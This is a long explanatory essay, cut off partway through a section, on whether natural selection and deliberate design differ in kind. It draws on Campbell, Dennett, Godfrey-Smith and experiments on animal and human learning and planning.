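# Do evolution and deliberate human design differ in kind? Selecting among built candidates versus simulating them first

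## What is being compared when evolution is set beside design?

Biological evolution and human design both produce intricate things that work, such as bats and aeroplanes. Biologists, engineers and philosophers have long compared the two processes, and they disagree about how alike they are. In *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977), the French geneticist François Jacob thought it misleading to liken natural selection to an engineer, chiefly because an engineer works from a plan and foresees the product. *Challenges in cybersecurity* (2021), a paper on what computer security can learn from biological defences, takes nearly the opposite view and calls the line between engineering and evolution ambiguous, partly because so much engineering consists of tinkering with parts already in place.

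Much of the disagreement concerns a designer's ability to test options in thought, on paper or in a model, and build only those that pass. In evolution, on the usual account, an organism has to exist before selection can act on it.

### Natural selection

Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions in 1970, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* starts from them. Individuals in a population differ, some of the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in these respects. A population would grow without limit if all its members bred, but food shortages, predators and disease prevent some from doing so. Darwin's example was a wolf with unusually long legs. It runs faster, catches more prey, starves less often and leaves more pups, many of them also long-legged. Over many generations, long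 legs spread through the population. Many rounds of selection, each building on the last, can turn a patch of light-sensitive skin into an eye.

The spread follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose each copy of the long-leg version of a gene multiplies a wolf's expected number of offspring by 1.05. In the simplest textbook model, with random mating and no luck, the ratio of long-leg copies to ordinary copies then grows by 5 per cent a generation. A version that starts at 1 per cent of all copies passes one half after about 94 generations and 99 per cent after about 188. The calculation uses only the present mix of genes and the present rates of reproduction, not what wolves will need in a thousand years.

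An organ takes longer to evolve than a single gene because many changes have to accumulate. Jacob borrows an example from the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, in which fish living in stagnant, oxygen-poor pools began swallowing air and absorbing oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus. A larger surface there was an advantage, so pouches appeared, grew, and eventually became lungs. The fish at every intermediate stage could breathe well enough to survive and reproduce.

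### Two loops

Comparing this with what an engineer does takes a few neutral words. A search process is any process that goes through possible options and ends with some of them kept. Each option is a candidate, whether it is a genome, a plan or a design for a bridge. Variation is the production of new candidates, and instantiation means making a candidate real in the setting where it has to work. Selection is the step at which some candidates stay and others go because of how they perform. (Biologists also use "natural selection" for the whole cycle.)

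Evolution then has the form of a loop, generate and select:

vary → instantiate → select → vary again

The designer's loop has one more step. Call it simulate then select:

vary → simulate → instantiate the survivors → select → vary again

Simulating a candidate means estimating how it would perform by running a stand-in for it, which may be a train of thought, a computer program or a physical object. The architect Antoni Gaudí worked out the shapes of his buildings with models made of ropes and weights, because a hanging rope settles into a curve that makes a good arch when turned upside down. According to *Evolutionary tinkering vs. rational engineering in the times of synthetic biology* (2018), his solutions were virtually identical to those that architects later found by computer. The ropes were useful because they were a model, meaning a stand-in that works enough like part of the world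 to predict it.

Selection in the world stays in the designer's loop, at the end. A bridge that passed every calculation can still fall down.

### Tyler's "evaluation under simulation"

In an undated essay and video on the website Lotus Artificial Life, Tim Tyler starts from what evolution and human design have in common. Both organisms and products have to be built and tested for their designs to be evaluated, a process people call research and development when humans do it. Simulation moves the building and testing to a setting where failure does little harm. For example, engineers build and test a virtual bridge before they build the real one.

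Tyler traces the technique back millions of years, to the origin of brains. A brain lets an animal predict what an action will lead to and choose accordingly. Richard Dawkins had made the same point in *The Selfish Gene*, writing that real trials take time and energy and real errors are often fatal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later ranked creatures partly by how much of their testing they can do in their heads. Tyler's best example is the male elephant seal. Two rivals roar and rear up to gauge each other's size, and the loser often retreats without much of a fight. If they are evenly matched, sizing each other up doesn't settle the contest, and sometimes they fight in earnest.

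Although an engineer can test a virtual bridge and a bacterium has no equivalent, Tyler's essay treats simulation as part of evolution. Simulation reduces the resources the evolutionary process needs for its tests, which makes evolution faster. The website's index describes the essay as being about how evolution performs evaluations under simulation. Natural selection produced brains that simulate, and people then built computers that simulate better. On this reading, the engineer's extra step is a late development within evolution, so the essay supports continuity between the two processes at least as much as contrast.

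Some of Tyler's cases use the word "simulation" too loosely, though. A seal that backs away from any rival bigger than itself may be following an inherited rule without simulating a fight. The candidate also shifts from a genome to a single action. Retreating spares the seal a dangerous action, but its genome is still subject to ordinary selection, because a seal that never mates leaves no pups. Female choice is a better example, since a female that rejects an unhealthy male rejects a combination of genes before any offspring carries it. Even there, a plain preference for healthy-looking males would have the same effect as the imagined consequences that Tyler describes. The virtual bridge is a clearer case of simulation than either, since it has parts that stand for the girders and the load.

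### Two questions in one slogan

Comparing evolution with design raises two questions that have separate answers. One is whether candidates arise blindly or with guidance, and the other is whether they are tested in reality or in a model of it. People often combine the two when they say that evolution gropes blindly in the real world while designers think first.

Variation is undirected, or "blind", when a candidate's usefulness does not make it more likely to appear, and guided when useful candidates are more likely to appear because of what would make them useful. Some disputes arise because writers use "blind" in different senses. In *The trial-and-error method*, Heylighen and Turchin (1996) separate the question of whether variation is guided from the question of how candidates are tested. They argue that trial and error works with any kind of variation, guided by foreknowledge or not,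 as long as bad trials drop out and good ones stay. The success of biological theory, which assumes undirected variation, shows that such variation is enough to produce adaptation, but not that adaptation requires it. The psychologist Donald Campbell included blindness in his name for the general method, "blind variation and selective retention", while Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied problem solving, left it out of theirs, "generate and test".

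With the two questions apart there are four possibilities, and all four are familiar.

| | Tested in reality | Tested in a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Undirected variation | Natural selection: mutations arise without regard to need, and the organisms live or die | An evolutionary algorithm that makes random changes to a robot's controller and scores each version in a simulator |
| Guided variation | A boatbuilder who knows why last year's boat rolled, builds this year's with a wider hull and takes it to sea | An engineer who proposes a bridge from known principles and calculates the loads before anyone builds it |

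The slogan compares only the top left and bottom right cells. Much engineering belongs in the same cell as the boatbuilder. *Evolution of Spots and Stripes in Cellular Automata* (2025), a paper about patterns bred on a computer grid, notes that engineering often involves trying many approaches and learning from many mistakes, so it is less opposed to evolution than it first appears.

The top right cell includes evolutionary algorithms that test their candidates in simulation. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that copies the Darwinian cycle. It stores candidates as strings of data, alters them at random and copies the better ones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a walking robot, where the program might measure how far each version gets before it falls and breed from those that got furthest. If the robot walks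 only in a simulator, the variation is as undirected as in nature, but no physical robot is tested. The same program would belong in the left-hand column if it used a physical robot.

Whether a case counts as selecting among built candidates or simulating them first depends on where the candidate has to work. Lehman and colleagues also describe digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for processor time and memory. These programs have to work only inside a computer, so one that fails to copy itself there has really failed. When a simulated robot falls over, by contrast, that is only evidence that a real one would. Some researchers therefore regard digital organisms as actual instances of evolution.

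Writers who use a single dividing line tend to find cases that don't fit. A forum post called *Optimisation* sorts cases into "selective", such as bacteria developing antibiotic resistance, and "predictive", such as a hacker finding a way into a secure system. It adds a third column, "weird mix", for cases such as dog breeding, and its author grants that the division is "not a perfect binary". Dog breeding looks less weird when one considers variation, testing and preference separately. The mutations are undirected and the test involves real dogs, as in nature, but the breeder adds a preference.

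### Tests with a goal and tests without one

That preference points to another contrast, which the table does not capture. A designer compares candidates with a goal, such as a bridge that carries a certain load at the lowest cost. Natural selection has no separate step in which a wolf's legs are graded and its number of pups is set by the grade. Reproduction is itself the test, and the whole result is which pups survive and breed.

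Darwin relied on the comparison between nature and the breeder, which holds in part because both determine which animals reproduce. But a breeder who mates the fastest horses with each other is aiming for speed, whereas nature has no aim. The same difference exists among digital systems. Lehman and colleagues distinguish algorithms with a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate by what the researcher hopes to get, from systems in which digital organisms simply compete and no formula defines the desired outcome. The walking robot is therefore comparable to the bred horses, and the digital organisms to wolves.

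When a designer sets a goal, the result can also meet the goal as written but not as intended. Natural selection cannot fail this way because nobody has written down a goal for it. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes from researchers in the field and sorted them into four groups, one of which consists of cases where the algorithm maximised the formula but missed what its author had meant by it.

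### Kind or degree, and under which description

Evolution and design would differ in kind if they worked in different ways, and only in degree if they did the same thing in different amounts or at different speeds. If someone at a locked door tries fifty keys in turn, a friend who tries them twice as fast differs only in degree. A locksmith who reads the number on the lock and picks out the matching key differs in kind.

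Simulating candidates before selecting one is hard to classify. It has the same structure as trying fifty keys in a copy of a lock at home, then taking only the one that works to the door. The person still tries one key after another, but doing so at home requires a copy faithful enough that a key that turns in it will also turn in the door. Someone who focuses on the trying will call the extra step a difference of degree, while someone who focuses on the copy, and what it takes to have one, will be inclined to call it a difference in kind.

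Comparing their products cannot settle whether evolution and design differ in kind. *Challenges in cybersecurity* imagines a kind of Turing test in which a judge tries to tell evolved things from engineered ones, and the judge might well do badly. An evolutionary algorithm designed antennas that flew on a NASA spacecraft in 2006, and *Evolutionary tinkering vs. rational engineering in the times of synthetic biology* reports that they performed about as well as the contractor's hand-designed ones. The same paper still calls evolution and engineering "essentially different" paths that often lead to the same result. This position is consistent, since methods as different as hanging ropes and running a computer program can yield the same arch.

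Besides asking whether evolution and design differ in kind or in degree, we can ask whether the difference depends on how we describe them. Suppose that for each bridge, an architect sketches twenty designs almost at random, rejects nineteen after doing the calculations, and builds the one that remains. To an observer who sees only the finished bridges, the variation looks guided, because almost all of them are sound. An observer who also sees the sketches finds undirected variation followed by strict selection. Both descriptions are accurate, but they differ on what counts as a candidate and when it counts as having appeared.

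In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021), John Wentworth proposed separating searches among things in a model from searches among things in the world. One reader replied that the two were "matters of degree, not kind". Another objected that a model is a physical thing too, so a search inside a model is already a search in the world. The first reply accepts that there is a difference to measure but denies that it comes in two kinds, while the second casts doubt on whether there is any line until somebody decides to draw it.

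Two years earlier, Abram Demski raised a similar doubt in *Selection vs Control* (2019) about a related distinction, between processes that can try many options and processes that get only one attempt. A chess program looks like a selection process because it considers many moves, scores each one and discards most of them. But against an opponent, it plays a single move and cannot take it back. Demski suggests that the distinction may be more between kinds of analysis than between kinds of object, and that some things, including the chess program, call for both kinds of analysis.

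## Is thinking trial and error carried out in the head?

The chess program in Demski's example rejects most of the moves it considers and plays one. Since before Darwin published on natural selection, some philosophers and psychologists have suspected that people arrive at ideas in much the same way, by generating many candidates in their heads and rejecting most of them before acting. If this view, here called the continuity thesis, is right, the designer's extra step is evolution's own procedure carried out in the head, where each failure does less harm.

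### Thought trials

The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain held that glass, soap, gunpowder and scarlet dye could only have been discovered by accident. In a passage quoted in Cziko's *Without Miracles*, he argued that such accidents would usually happen to people already running many trials with the materials. He thought a new construction took so many trials that nobody would persist without some fascination for the subject. Bain's inventors mostly handled physical materials, but in 1881 the French philosopher Paul Souriau described the same trial and error in thought alone. In his account, people with a problem know what the last idea in the series has to achieve but not which idea to begin with, so they start at random and turn back from each false route.

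Bain's book came out in 1855, four years before *On the Origin of Species*. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, says that a family friend recommended it to Darwin while he was writing the *Origin*, and that Darwin bought it but never read it. So the likeness between invention and evolution did not begin as a metaphor borrowed from biology. Cziko quotes eight writers, from Bain to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who held some version of the idea, but he grants that none of them offered strong arguments or evidence for it.

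Donald Campbell gave the thesis its general form in a 1960 paper. He claimed that every real gain in knowledge, and every improvement in how well a system fits its surroundings, comes from blind variation and selective retention. One objection is that people don't try everything. For example, a mechanic fixing a car that won't start leaves the exhaust alone. Campbell answered that the knowledge in such shortcuts originally came from blind trials, and that the shortcuts themselves still use variation and selection at some level, as a substitute for exploring physically or dying from a mistake.

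Cziko explains the substitution with a blind man who has to find his way out of a strange house. If he has only his hands, he must feel along every wall, and he may fall down the stairs. A cane lets him probe the space ahead. A device that turns distance into pitch lets him search a whole room while standing still. He still has to guess where the door is, but a wrong guess now takes almost no effort and puts him in almost no danger.

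Thinking takes the substitution further. Someone about to buy a piano can stand in the living room and imagine the sofa under the window, see that the piano would then block the bookcase, and try another arrangement. In the dealer's showroom, the same person can do this from memory. Campbell called these imagined attempts thought trials. Whatever survives them goes on to a real trial, where it may still fail, so his account has the same structure as the designer's loop. Principia Cybernetica, an online reference work on systems theory, summarises the idea by calling stored knowledge a vicarious selector, because it selects in advance what the environment would select.

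Campbell applied this idea to chimpanzees that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler studied on Tenerife between 1913 and 1920. When Köhler hung bananas out of reach, the chimpanzees often paused, then stacked boxes and climbed up in one continuous run. Köhler credited them with insight, which he contrasted with the random scrambling of chickens. Campbell interpreted the pause as trial and error carried out in the head. But an animal would also pause if it were remembering an old trick or simply noticing the boxes, and Köhler had no way to count trials inside a chimpanzee's head. Campbell admitted that his theory was very difficult to test in studies of problem solving. Simonton points out that he also never defined "blind", and researchers now dispute whether new ideas arise as blindly as mutations do.

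The philosopher Karl Popper, whose views were close to Campbell's, famously said that by testing our theories in argument, we let them die in our stead.

### Why Dennett thought it had to be so

Dennett (1975), in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, tried to show that any complete psychology would have to include something like Campbell's hypothesis. In his account, economists explain prices by assuming that people know what they want and how to get it, and they leave psychologists to explain how such people are possible. A psychologist who answers that there is something intelligent inside the head still has to explain how that thing can be intelligent.

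Darwin had already avoided this problem in explaining living things. Mutation and early death require no understanding, yet they lead to wings and eyes that look like the work of an engineer. The psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that animals tend to repeat actions that were followed by reward and drop the others, suggested a similar explanation for behaviour. An animal can improve this way without anyone, inside or outside the animal, knowing why the improvement works.

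Monkeys and people often work out a course of action that nothing has yet rewarded. The behaviourists who built on the law could not make it cover such cases, because as it stood it applied only to actions already performed. In the version of the essay reprinted in *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1978) proposes that some animals carry a second, inner environment, meaning any part of the brain that gives feedback on possible actions before the animal performs them. Inner environments could arise by mutation, without foresight. Some would favour harmful actions and others would make no difference, but a few would happen to favour actions that also worked in the outside world. Animals with those would learn faster and die less often.

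Dennett also makes a stronger claim, that all genuine learning and invention must include generate and test somewhere. Learning gives a system a new design, and the information that specifies that design has to come from somewhere. If a programmer supplies all of it, the programmer did the designing. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, the designing happened earlier. Otherwise, the old design leaves something open, and something arbitrary fills the gap, either a random event inside the system or an unplanned input. The result will be better than chance only if the old design can select among these contributions, rejecting the bad ones and keeping others.

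The last step is doubtful because an unplanned input need not be one candidate among several. When the locksmith reads the number on a lock, he takes in something he could not have foreseen, and he picks the right key without rejecting any others. Dennett would ask where the locksmith got this skill, as he does of every skilled generator, and he expects the answer to lead back to generate and test. The locksmith's ability to read presumably does come from some mixture of schooling and evolution, but that history doesn't show that he is using trial and error when he picks the key. Dennett himself calls the argument "as intuitive as it is sketchy".

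Dennett (2001) returned to the difference between present search and past search in *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?*, an address to the American Philosophical Association. He imagines that Dr Frankenstein builds a robot called Spakesheare, which writes a play called *Spamlet*. If the text was in the robot's memory all along, Frankenstein did the searching and the robot only typed. If the robot received only a stock of invented memories and an urge to write, it had to put scenes together and discard most of them itself. The play could be identical in both cases, so here too the process cannot be inferred from the product, which counts against Dennett's thesis as much as it supports it. Dennett answers Picasso's boast that he doesn't seek but finds by pointing to the dozens of drawings on a single theme that Picasso signed and sold. The drawings are evidence of a search on paper, but not of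 what happened before the first one.

### The tower of generate and test

In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) arranges these ideas as a tower of four kinds of creature, each with a new way of finding out what works.

Darwinian creatures are the lowest level in Dennett's scheme. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes generate candidates, which at this level are whole organisms, and life in the world tests them. Those that fail die or leave no offspring. Behaviour that evolves this way can be impressive but quite inflexible. Dennett's best illustration is the beaver, which hates the sound of running water. When the ethologist Lars Wilsson played recordings of it, beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud.

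One floor up are Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. They try out different actions during their own lives, and built-in reinforcers test those actions. Food makes the preceding action more likely next time, and injury makes it less likely. Since each candidate is now a single action, most failures only waste time or effort or cause some pain, though a few still kill. The reinforcers come from natural selection, on the floor below, because an animal born with the wiring reversed, so that injury encouraged it, would not live long.

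A Popperian creature generates possible actions and tests them in its inner environment before performing any. A bad idea wastes only a moment's thought, unless it wrongly passes the test and the animal suffers the consequences of acting on it, as a Skinnerian creature would. The method therefore depends on how much accurate information the inner environment holds about the outer one. Without that information, consulting it would be no better than flipping a coin. The inner environment does not have to be a replica. Dennett (1996), in *Kinds of Minds*, jokes that a little stove in your head would then have to burn the little finger in your head. He likes flight simulators as an example but finds them too literal. A pilot who learned about emergencies from a book would be equally Popperian, if less well prepared.

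The top floor belongs to Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory. Gregory observed that a pair of scissors makes its user cleverer, because the user benefits from the thought that went into its design. Words do the same on a much larger scale. People generate candidates partly from other people's ideas and test them with arithmetic, records and standards that others worked out, so other people have already suffered much of the failure. Dennett adds science as a further step, in which people make their mistakes in public so that others can help correct them. An engineer who calculates the loads on a bridge is also a Gregorian creature, since hardly any engineer has had to discover the strength of steel alone. *Evolutions Building Evolutions*, a forum post that extends Dennett's scheme, gives a smaller example. The writer tested many versions of the post on an imagined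 reader, which was far quicker than testing them on real ones.

The tower combines two claims. The first is that selection on the lower floors produced the equipment for the higher ones. The second is that every floor, including thinking, works by generating candidates and testing them. Only the second makes simulating candidates and then selecting among them the same sort of process as natural selection. The first is not enough, because natural selection also produced kidneys, which don't filter blood by trial and error.

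### Learning without trial and error

The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith largely accepts the claim about origins but disputes the claim about operation. His main counterexample is classical conditioning, the kind of learning Ivan Pavlov made famous. A dog that has often heard a bell before its dinner comes to salivate at the bell. It has learned that the bell predicts food, and it now produces an existing response sooner, without trying out several responses and keeping the one that was rewarded.

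The machinery for learning an association can be very simple. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, describes three neurons, which we can call Food, Bell and Drool. At first, only Food can make Drool fire. When the bell and the food come together, Bell and Drool fire at about the same time, and the connection between them grows stronger, until Bell can make Drool fire alone. An animal with this circuit could benefit from what it learned even if it could not tell a good outcome from a bad one. But such an animal could not learn to press a lever for food. It might learn to expect food whenever it happened to press the lever, but that expectation would not make it press.

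Godfrey-Smith relies on a 2013 review of invertebrate learning by Clint Perry, Andrew Barron and Ken Cheng to compare which animals have classical conditioning and which learn by trial and error. Conditioning occurs in almost all groups of animals with a left and a right side, even in a nematode worm with 302 neurons, and there is a report of it in a sea anemone, which lies outside those groups. Trial-and-error learning is patchier. Researchers have found it in bees, crabs and crickets but have not reported it in spiders, wasps or any worm. If those gaps are real, many animals can be conditioned but can't learn by trial and error, and none show the reverse. Natural selection then most likely produced conditioning first, giving animals a way to adapt within a lifetime that does not itself work by selection, and trial-and-error learning evolved later, probably several times.

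Classical conditioning is a serious problem for Campbell as well as for Dennett. Natural selection produced it, which fits Campbell's claim that every shortcut owes its usefulness to earlier blind trials, but it conflicts with his claim that every shortcut also involves blind variation and selection as it operates.

Godfrey-Smith lists several weaknesses in the evidence. Experimenters seldom publish failures to find an ability, so some of the gaps may be unreported. The biologist Björn Brembs doubts that most experiments can cleanly separate the two kinds of learning, because an animal that presses a lever also experiences the press, and can learn that this experience predicts food just as a bell does. Nematodes avoid food that has made them ill, which could count as either kind. A determined selectionist might also treat the connection that grows stronger as the winner among many candidate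 connections. This would save the thesis, but might reduce it to a way of describing things.

### How low is the bar for simulation?

Godfrey-Smith also objects that Dennett counts far too many animals as Popperian. In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett includes mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and many invertebrates, arguing that they use information from their surroundings to sort through their options before acting. His examples include bodily reactions such as vertigo and nausea. A crawling baby refuses to cross a pane of glass over a drop, even though it has never fallen, and a rat that was made to vomit after eating a new food will avoid anything that smells like it.

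Godfrey-Smith replies that if some filtering by experience is enough, classical conditioning already qualifies, and the Popperian floor is no different from the one Dennett left out. In a test of consequences, the animal works out what an action would lead to and accepts or rejects it on that basis. This preserves generate and test because the animal puts a candidate action through a trial, whereas a filter only stops certain actions. People are clearly Popperian by this standard. Some mammals and birds might be, but Godfrey-Smith thinks that question is unsettled. He suspects that the ability depends on causal reasoning, since the animal has to work out what would happen if it did something it is not doing.

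Dennett later partly conceded the point. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, a reply to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, Dennett (2018) calls his four creatures caricatures and admits that he had skimped on how one could evolve into the next. He now places cases such as the vomiting rat in between. The rat rejects an option early if it "smells" bad, which has the same advantage as a simulated trial, but the rat has only "a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model". In-between cases fit Dennett's view, since he wants gradual change with plateaus along the way.

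For the comparison with design, though, Godfrey-Smith's stricter standard is more useful. If an engineer changes the load on a virtual bridge or the thickness of a girder, the prediction changes too. By contrast, a smell that has become disgusting stays disgusting even when the food is harmless, as it was for the rat, whose illness came from an injection.

Godfrey-Smith thinks the abilities above the tower's Skinnerian level don't form further levels, because they need not appear in any particular order. Bees can learn to choose the larger of two objects and then apply the rule to objects of new sizes. Other animals may understand that they could cause an effect they have only observed. Some build inner maps, and some copy each other, including a tortoise and a stingray, neither of which is very social. Simulating one's own actions probably draws on one or more of these abilities, but which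 ones may vary by species.

Imitation does not depend on reaching the Popperian floor. Godfrey-Smith cites a 1989 model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers. In a population where everybody learns by trial and error, a mutant that copies others does just as well without the loss of fitness that learning involves, so copiers spread. As they become common, they increasingly copy one another, and when the environment changes they go on copying behaviour that no longer works. Learners then have the advantage again. The population settles into a mixture, and on Rogers's assumptions its average fitness is no higher than when everybody learned alone. Borrowing other people's results is therefore not automatically an improvement, although the order of Dennett's floors suggests that it is. Godfrey-Smith accepts that someone may yet discover a single innovation behind several of these abilities, which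 would restore part of the tower.

### Repeating what paid, or acting from a model

An animal that repeats whatever was rewarded and an animal that predicts consequences will usually do the same thing. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the consequence of an action without letting the animal discover the change by acting.

Dennett's *Kinds of Minds* describes a simple version that behaviourists stumbled on in the 1930s and 1940s. They let rats wander through a maze that contained no food. When the experimenters later put something the rats valued in the maze, these rats found it much faster than newcomers did, although nothing had rewarded them for the right turns. Some behaviourists answered that exploring must satisfy a curiosity drive and so be its own reward. That explains why the rats explored, but not how they later knew which way to go. The rats had evidently stored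 something about the layout, but that doesn't show that they tried out routes in their heads.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported a sharper test in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). They taught hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whatever they did. Then they used injections to make one group ill after eating the earned food and a control group ill after eating the free food. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it no longer produced anything, so they could not learn from new results. In two experiments, the rats that had turned against the earned food pressed less than the controls.

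Both groups had earned their food by pressing and both had been ill, so a habit formed by past rewards should have been equally strong in both. The difference makes sense only if a rat knows which food the lever used to bring and acts on how much it now wants that food. However, practice can remove this effect. Adams reported in 1982 that rats with 100 rewarded presses were sensitive to the change, while rats with 500 kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. So the same species can act from a prediction early in training and from habit later on. Such habits may be harder to produce in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five failed attempts to do so in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018).

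These rats meet Godfrey-Smith's standard in one respect, since they respond to a consequence they have not yet met at the lever. But a rat that knows "lever brings pellets" and "pellets are nasty" can put the two together without comparing a range of actions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rats have a small model of the world, but little evidence about whether they generate candidate actions. Godfrey-Smith also describes a study in which rats first drank a sweet mixture of orange and lime and then tasted lime alone. Rats that got the lime unsweetened later liked orange more than rats that got it sweet, as if they had worked out which flavour the sugar came with. Researchers on conditioning have associative explanations for this sort of result that involve no reasoning.

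Experimenters can give people a slightly harder choice. In *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors* (2011), Nathaniel Daw and colleagues had 17 volunteers each make 201 two-step choices in a brain scanner. The first step offered two options, A and B. A led to one pair of pictures, here called the red pair, 70 per cent of the time and to another, the blue pair, 30 per cent of the time. B had the opposite odds. The volunteers then chose a picture from the pair they had reached, and each picture's chance of paying money drifted slowly over the session.

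The trials that distinguish the two ways of choosing are those on which someone chose A, landed on the less likely blue pair, and won. Someone who repeats rewarded choices will choose A again, while someone who uses a model of the task will switch to B, because B leads to blue more often. Suppose the best blue picture now wins 70 per cent of the time and the best red one 40 per cent. Choosing A then gives a 49 per cent chance of winning (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7), and choosing B gives a 61 per cent chance (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7).

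The volunteers did some of both. On a scale from 0 for pure repetition to 1 for pure use of the model, the typical volunteer scored about 0.4. Activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards, also reflected a mixture. For a while, these results seemed to show two distinct systems in one head, a Skinnerian one and something closer to a Popperian one.

Later work questioned both the evidence for planning and the evidence for habit. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015) that an agent can produce the behaviour taken as evidence of planning without planning. It only needs to treat the place where it was last rewarded as a cue and learn which first choice tends to be rewarded after that cue. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare argued in *Humans Primarily Use Model-Based Inference in the Two-Stage Task* (2020)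 that the apparent habit was partly an artefact of how the task was explained. When they explained it more clearly, with a story that gave reasons for the odds, people relied on a model of the task almost throughout. On their account, many earlier volunteers had also been using a model, but a wrong one. The objection from Akam and his colleagues applies most strongly to animals, which need thousands of trials to learn the task and so have time to learn such cues. Well-instructed people start using the structure of the task almost at once, and it is hard to see how habit could explain that.

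The crows in Godfrey-Smith's argument had a harder task, because they had to come up with an action they had never performed. For example, an animal that watches the wind shake a branch and bring down fruit may learn to expect fruit when the wind blows. Another kind of animal would realise that it could shake the branch itself. Alex Taylor and colleagues, in *Of Babies and Birds* (2014), built a comparable puzzle box for two-year-old children and for New Caledonian crows, which make their own tools in the wild. Both could see events in the box that released a reward, and both could then cause those events by a new action. The children did so and the crows did not, although the crows readily repeated actions that had already been rewarded.

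Failing one task is weak evidence that a species lacks an ability. In 2015 Ivo Jacobs and colleagues published a rejoinder, *Corvids Create Novel Causal Interventions After All*, and Taylor's group answered that the evidence was inconclusive. In 2019 Romana Gruber, Taylor and others reported that crows of the same species could carry out a sequence of tool tasks while keeping in mind tools and boxes they could no longer see. If both results from Taylor's laboratory hold up, a crow can plan several steps ahead with actions it knows and still fail to turn something it has watched into a new action. One would expect this mixture from Godfrey-Smith's network but not from a tower.

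All these experiments infer what happens in the head from what the animal does. Recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, come closer to observing the candidates directly. Many of its neurons are place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. By recording enough of them, a researcher can tell which place the brain is representing, and sometimes it is somewhere other than the animal's current location.

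In *Hippocampal Place-Cell Sequences Depict Future Paths to Remembered Goals* (2013), Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded place cells in four rats searching for liquid chocolate in an arena two metres square with 36 small wells. On every other trial, the chocolate was in a "home" well that changed daily, and on the rest its location was unpredictable. Before a rat set off for home, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path from where it stood to the home well. The path resembled the one the rat was about to take, even when it had never run home from that starting point, so the route could hardly have come from a stored habit.

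A trial in thought needs alternatives, and a path that leads to the right place could be a plan the rat has already settled on. Kenneth Kay and colleagues, in *Constant Sub-second Cycling Between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus* (2020), found something more like alternatives. As rats ran towards a fork in a maze, their place cells could alternate between representing the left arm and the right, switching about eight times a second. The recording shows both candidates but not anything that scores them.

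Some evidence also suggests that some of these sequences have little to do with the next choice. Anna Gillespie and colleagues, in *Hippocampal Replay Reflects Specific Past Experiences Rather Than a Plan for Subsequent Choice* (2021), recorded from rats in a maze with eight arms. The bursts tended to represent places where the rats had previously found reward and places they had not visited for some time, and did not predict where a rat would go next. Gillespie and colleagues think such bursts may help maintain memories. However, Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody found in 2017 that silencing part of the hippocampus made rats rely less on planning in a version of the two-step task. The region therefore seems to contribute to acting from a model, but perhaps only by supplying the map. Nobody has yet observed a rat's brain run through several routes, reject the bad ones and send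 the animal along the one that was left, as thinking would require if Campbell was right about rats.

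## Are new ideas produced as blindly as mutations?

A route, a plan or a theory has to be produced before it can be tested. A rat's brain might produce routes at random, or start with those that lead roughly towards the chocolate. Campbell thought that new ideas arise blindly, and his critics replied that they arise from what people already know about a problem. Part of this long dispute is about what "blind" means.

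### Three meanings of "blind"

Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, distinguishes three senses in which variation can be called blind. It is undirected if usefulness does not affect which variants appear, random if every candidate has the same chance of appearing, and unjustified if nobody can know in advance whether a candidate will be worth having. Biologists who call mutation blind mean that it is undirected, and Kronfeldner thinks a comparison with human thought should use the same meaning. Anyone who adjusts the definition until it fits both mutation and thought has assumed the similarity in question.

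The philosopher Elliott Sober made the biologists' meaning exact in 1992. Take a gene with two versions, A and a. Let u be the probability that A mutates into a, let v be the probability that a mutates into A, and let w stand for the fitness of each version, roughly the number of offspring its carriers can expect. Mutation towards a is directed if both of these hold:

- u > v
- u > v because w(a) > w(A)

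The word "because" matters most, since a useful mutation can be more probable than a harmful one and still be undirected. Suppose long legs are useful, and a quirk in the chemistry of that stretch of DNA makes the ordinary version of the wolf's leg gene mutate into the long-leg version three times as often as the reverse. The first condition holds but the second fails, since the chemistry would favour the same mutation if long legs were a handicap. Real mutation rates differ between parts of a genome, and ultraviolet light and some chemicals raise them. Campbell blurred this point in 1960 by writing that a correct trial must be no more likely than an incorrect one, a standard that mutations themselves might not meet.

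Sober's condition is incomplete because it only compares two rates. If a need for long legs doubled the rate of the long-leg mutation, but the reverse mutation was still more common, the change would count as undirected. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1972 idea of coupling covers this case. Variation and selection are coupled if the factors that decide which variants survive also influence which variants arise, and decoupled if the two sets of factors are unrelated. Coupling can be weak or strong. Lamarck's theory of evolution assumed complete coupling, in which the environment produces only useful changes, so selection has nothing to remove.

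The three senses give different answers for mutations and for human guesses.

| Sense of "blind" | Mutations | Human guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Undirected: usefulness does not affect the chance of appearing | Yes, on the standard view | No, according to Kronfeldner |
| Random: all candidates are equally likely | No | No |
| Unjustified: nobody can know in advance whether a candidate will work | Yes | Yes, if the idea is really new |

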